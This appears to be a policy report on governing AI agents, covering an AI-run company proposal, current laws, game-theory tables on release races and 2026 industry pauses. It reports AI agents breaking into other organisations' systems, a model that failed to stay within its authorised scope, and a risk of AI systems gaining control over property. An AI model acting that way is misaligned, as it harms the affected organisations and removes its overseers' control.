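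The company would need money and computing power to pursue its goals, and a court could take these away if the company caused harm. The AI systems in charge would therefore have a reason to obey the law and supervise any agents they gave authority to. Companies that supervised badly would tend to lose their resources and disappear. This theory assumes that the systems respond to losses much as a business would.

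An agent that breaks into a server does not need a certificate, so the scheme would work better for contracts and payments than for hacking. Owners might also put very little money into an A-corp and leave its victims with nothing to collect. The most serious drawback is that AI systems would gain practical control over property. Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections to their proposal. Requiring human owners provides some protection, but owners who no longer understand the business may approve whatever its managers suggest.

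### Which laws reach agents now

Several new laws regulate the models inside agents or the companies that develop them. They have much less to say about whether a shopping agent is loyal:

| Law | What it does | How far it reaches agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | It covers the model inside an agent, but not commissions or most everyday errors |
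| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Requires risk controls and human oversight for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | It covers an agent put to one of those uses, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents | It covers the model and its developer, but most harm to individual users is too small |
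| California's AB 316 | Stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy | It covers any agent whose harm leads to a lawsuit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Provides for audits | Its value for agents depends on whether auditors examine tools and permissions as well as models |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have the strongest penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI earned that amount about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. SB 53 may still influence companies by making their promises and serious incidents known.

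The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment that took effect in July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay reduces immediate costs for businesses, but many agents may become established before the rules apply.

Stanford HAI argues that both the EU AI Act and American state laws fit agents poorly because their duties apply only to predefined uses or decisions. An agent that books a more expensive hotel to earn a commission may fall outside every category. Older consumer law could fill part of this gap. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its guidelines call for endorsers to disclose payments that might affect their credibility. Its cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising, so it has yet to establish how these powers apply to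 an agent that chooses and buys without showing anyone an endorsement.

### When would two competing firms hold back?

Companies can also slow down without a law. Suppose firms A and B each have a risky new agent and must either release it now or hold it until it is safer. The figures are invented annual profits in billions of dollars.

| | B holds back | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
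| A releases now | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If B holds back, A earns $2 billion more by releasing its agent. If B releases, A earns $3 billion more by doing the same. B faces the same choice, so both release and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had waited. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both firms may release even if they sincerely agree that waiting is better.

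The result changes if a firm that releases early expects to pay for the harm, through fines, compensation or lost customers:

| Expected cost of releasing early | A's best choice if B holds back | A's best choice if B releases | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Release: 10 beats 8 | Release: 5 beats 2 | Both release |
| $2.5 billion | Hold back: 8 beats 7.5 | Release: 2.5 beats 2 | Both hold back only if each trusts the other to do so |
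| $4 billion | Hold back: 8 beats 6 | Hold back: 2 beats 1 | Both hold back |

In the middle row, outside inspectors could persuade both firms to wait by showing each that the other was keeping its word. They would achieve little in the first row, because a firm would release early even if it knew its rival was waiting.

Firms may also hold back if they expect to face the same choice every year. Suppose A waits as long as B does, but if B breaks the agreement, A releases early in every later year. By breaking it, B would gain $2 billion in the first year and lose $3 billion in each later one. That would pay only if B valued each year's profit at less than 40% of the previous year's. Few firms are normally that impatient, but a firm might be if it expected the early winner to keep the whole market.

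### What the companies did

Anthropic's policy in February 2026 closely matches the first table. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a large lead loses less by pausing because it can still be ahead afterward.

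OpenAI did hold back later that year, after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

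These decisions were too costly to be only publicity, and they show that a company can stop without a law or an agreement. However, not all of its competitors stopped too. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer, but released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI itself launched dots on the existing GPT-6 Astra model a day after the news about GPT-6.1, and had launched GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

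OpenAI's behaviour looks most like the bottom row, in which a firm expects to lose more from a particular release than from waiting. An agent that ignores its limits could lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost business customers. The people in charge may also have cared about the harm itself, which a table of profits leaves out. Either way, the pauses followed specific failures inside one company, so they are weak evidence that firms would hold back over a danger that had not yet embarrassed them or that fell mainly on others.

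In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more lasting measures: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could provide the trust needed in the middle row, if they can see enough and tell outsiders what they find.

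Coordination is harder. Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he noted that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). One large competitor that refuses to wait can make waiting unprofitable for the rest. Competition law also discourages rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, so companies might need government approval to slow down together.

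On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Unlike Amodei's individual commitment, the accord includes the main rivals, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Auditors could help the companies trust one another enough to wait if they already expect early release to be expensive. But a company that expects others to bear most of the cost still earns more by releasing first.
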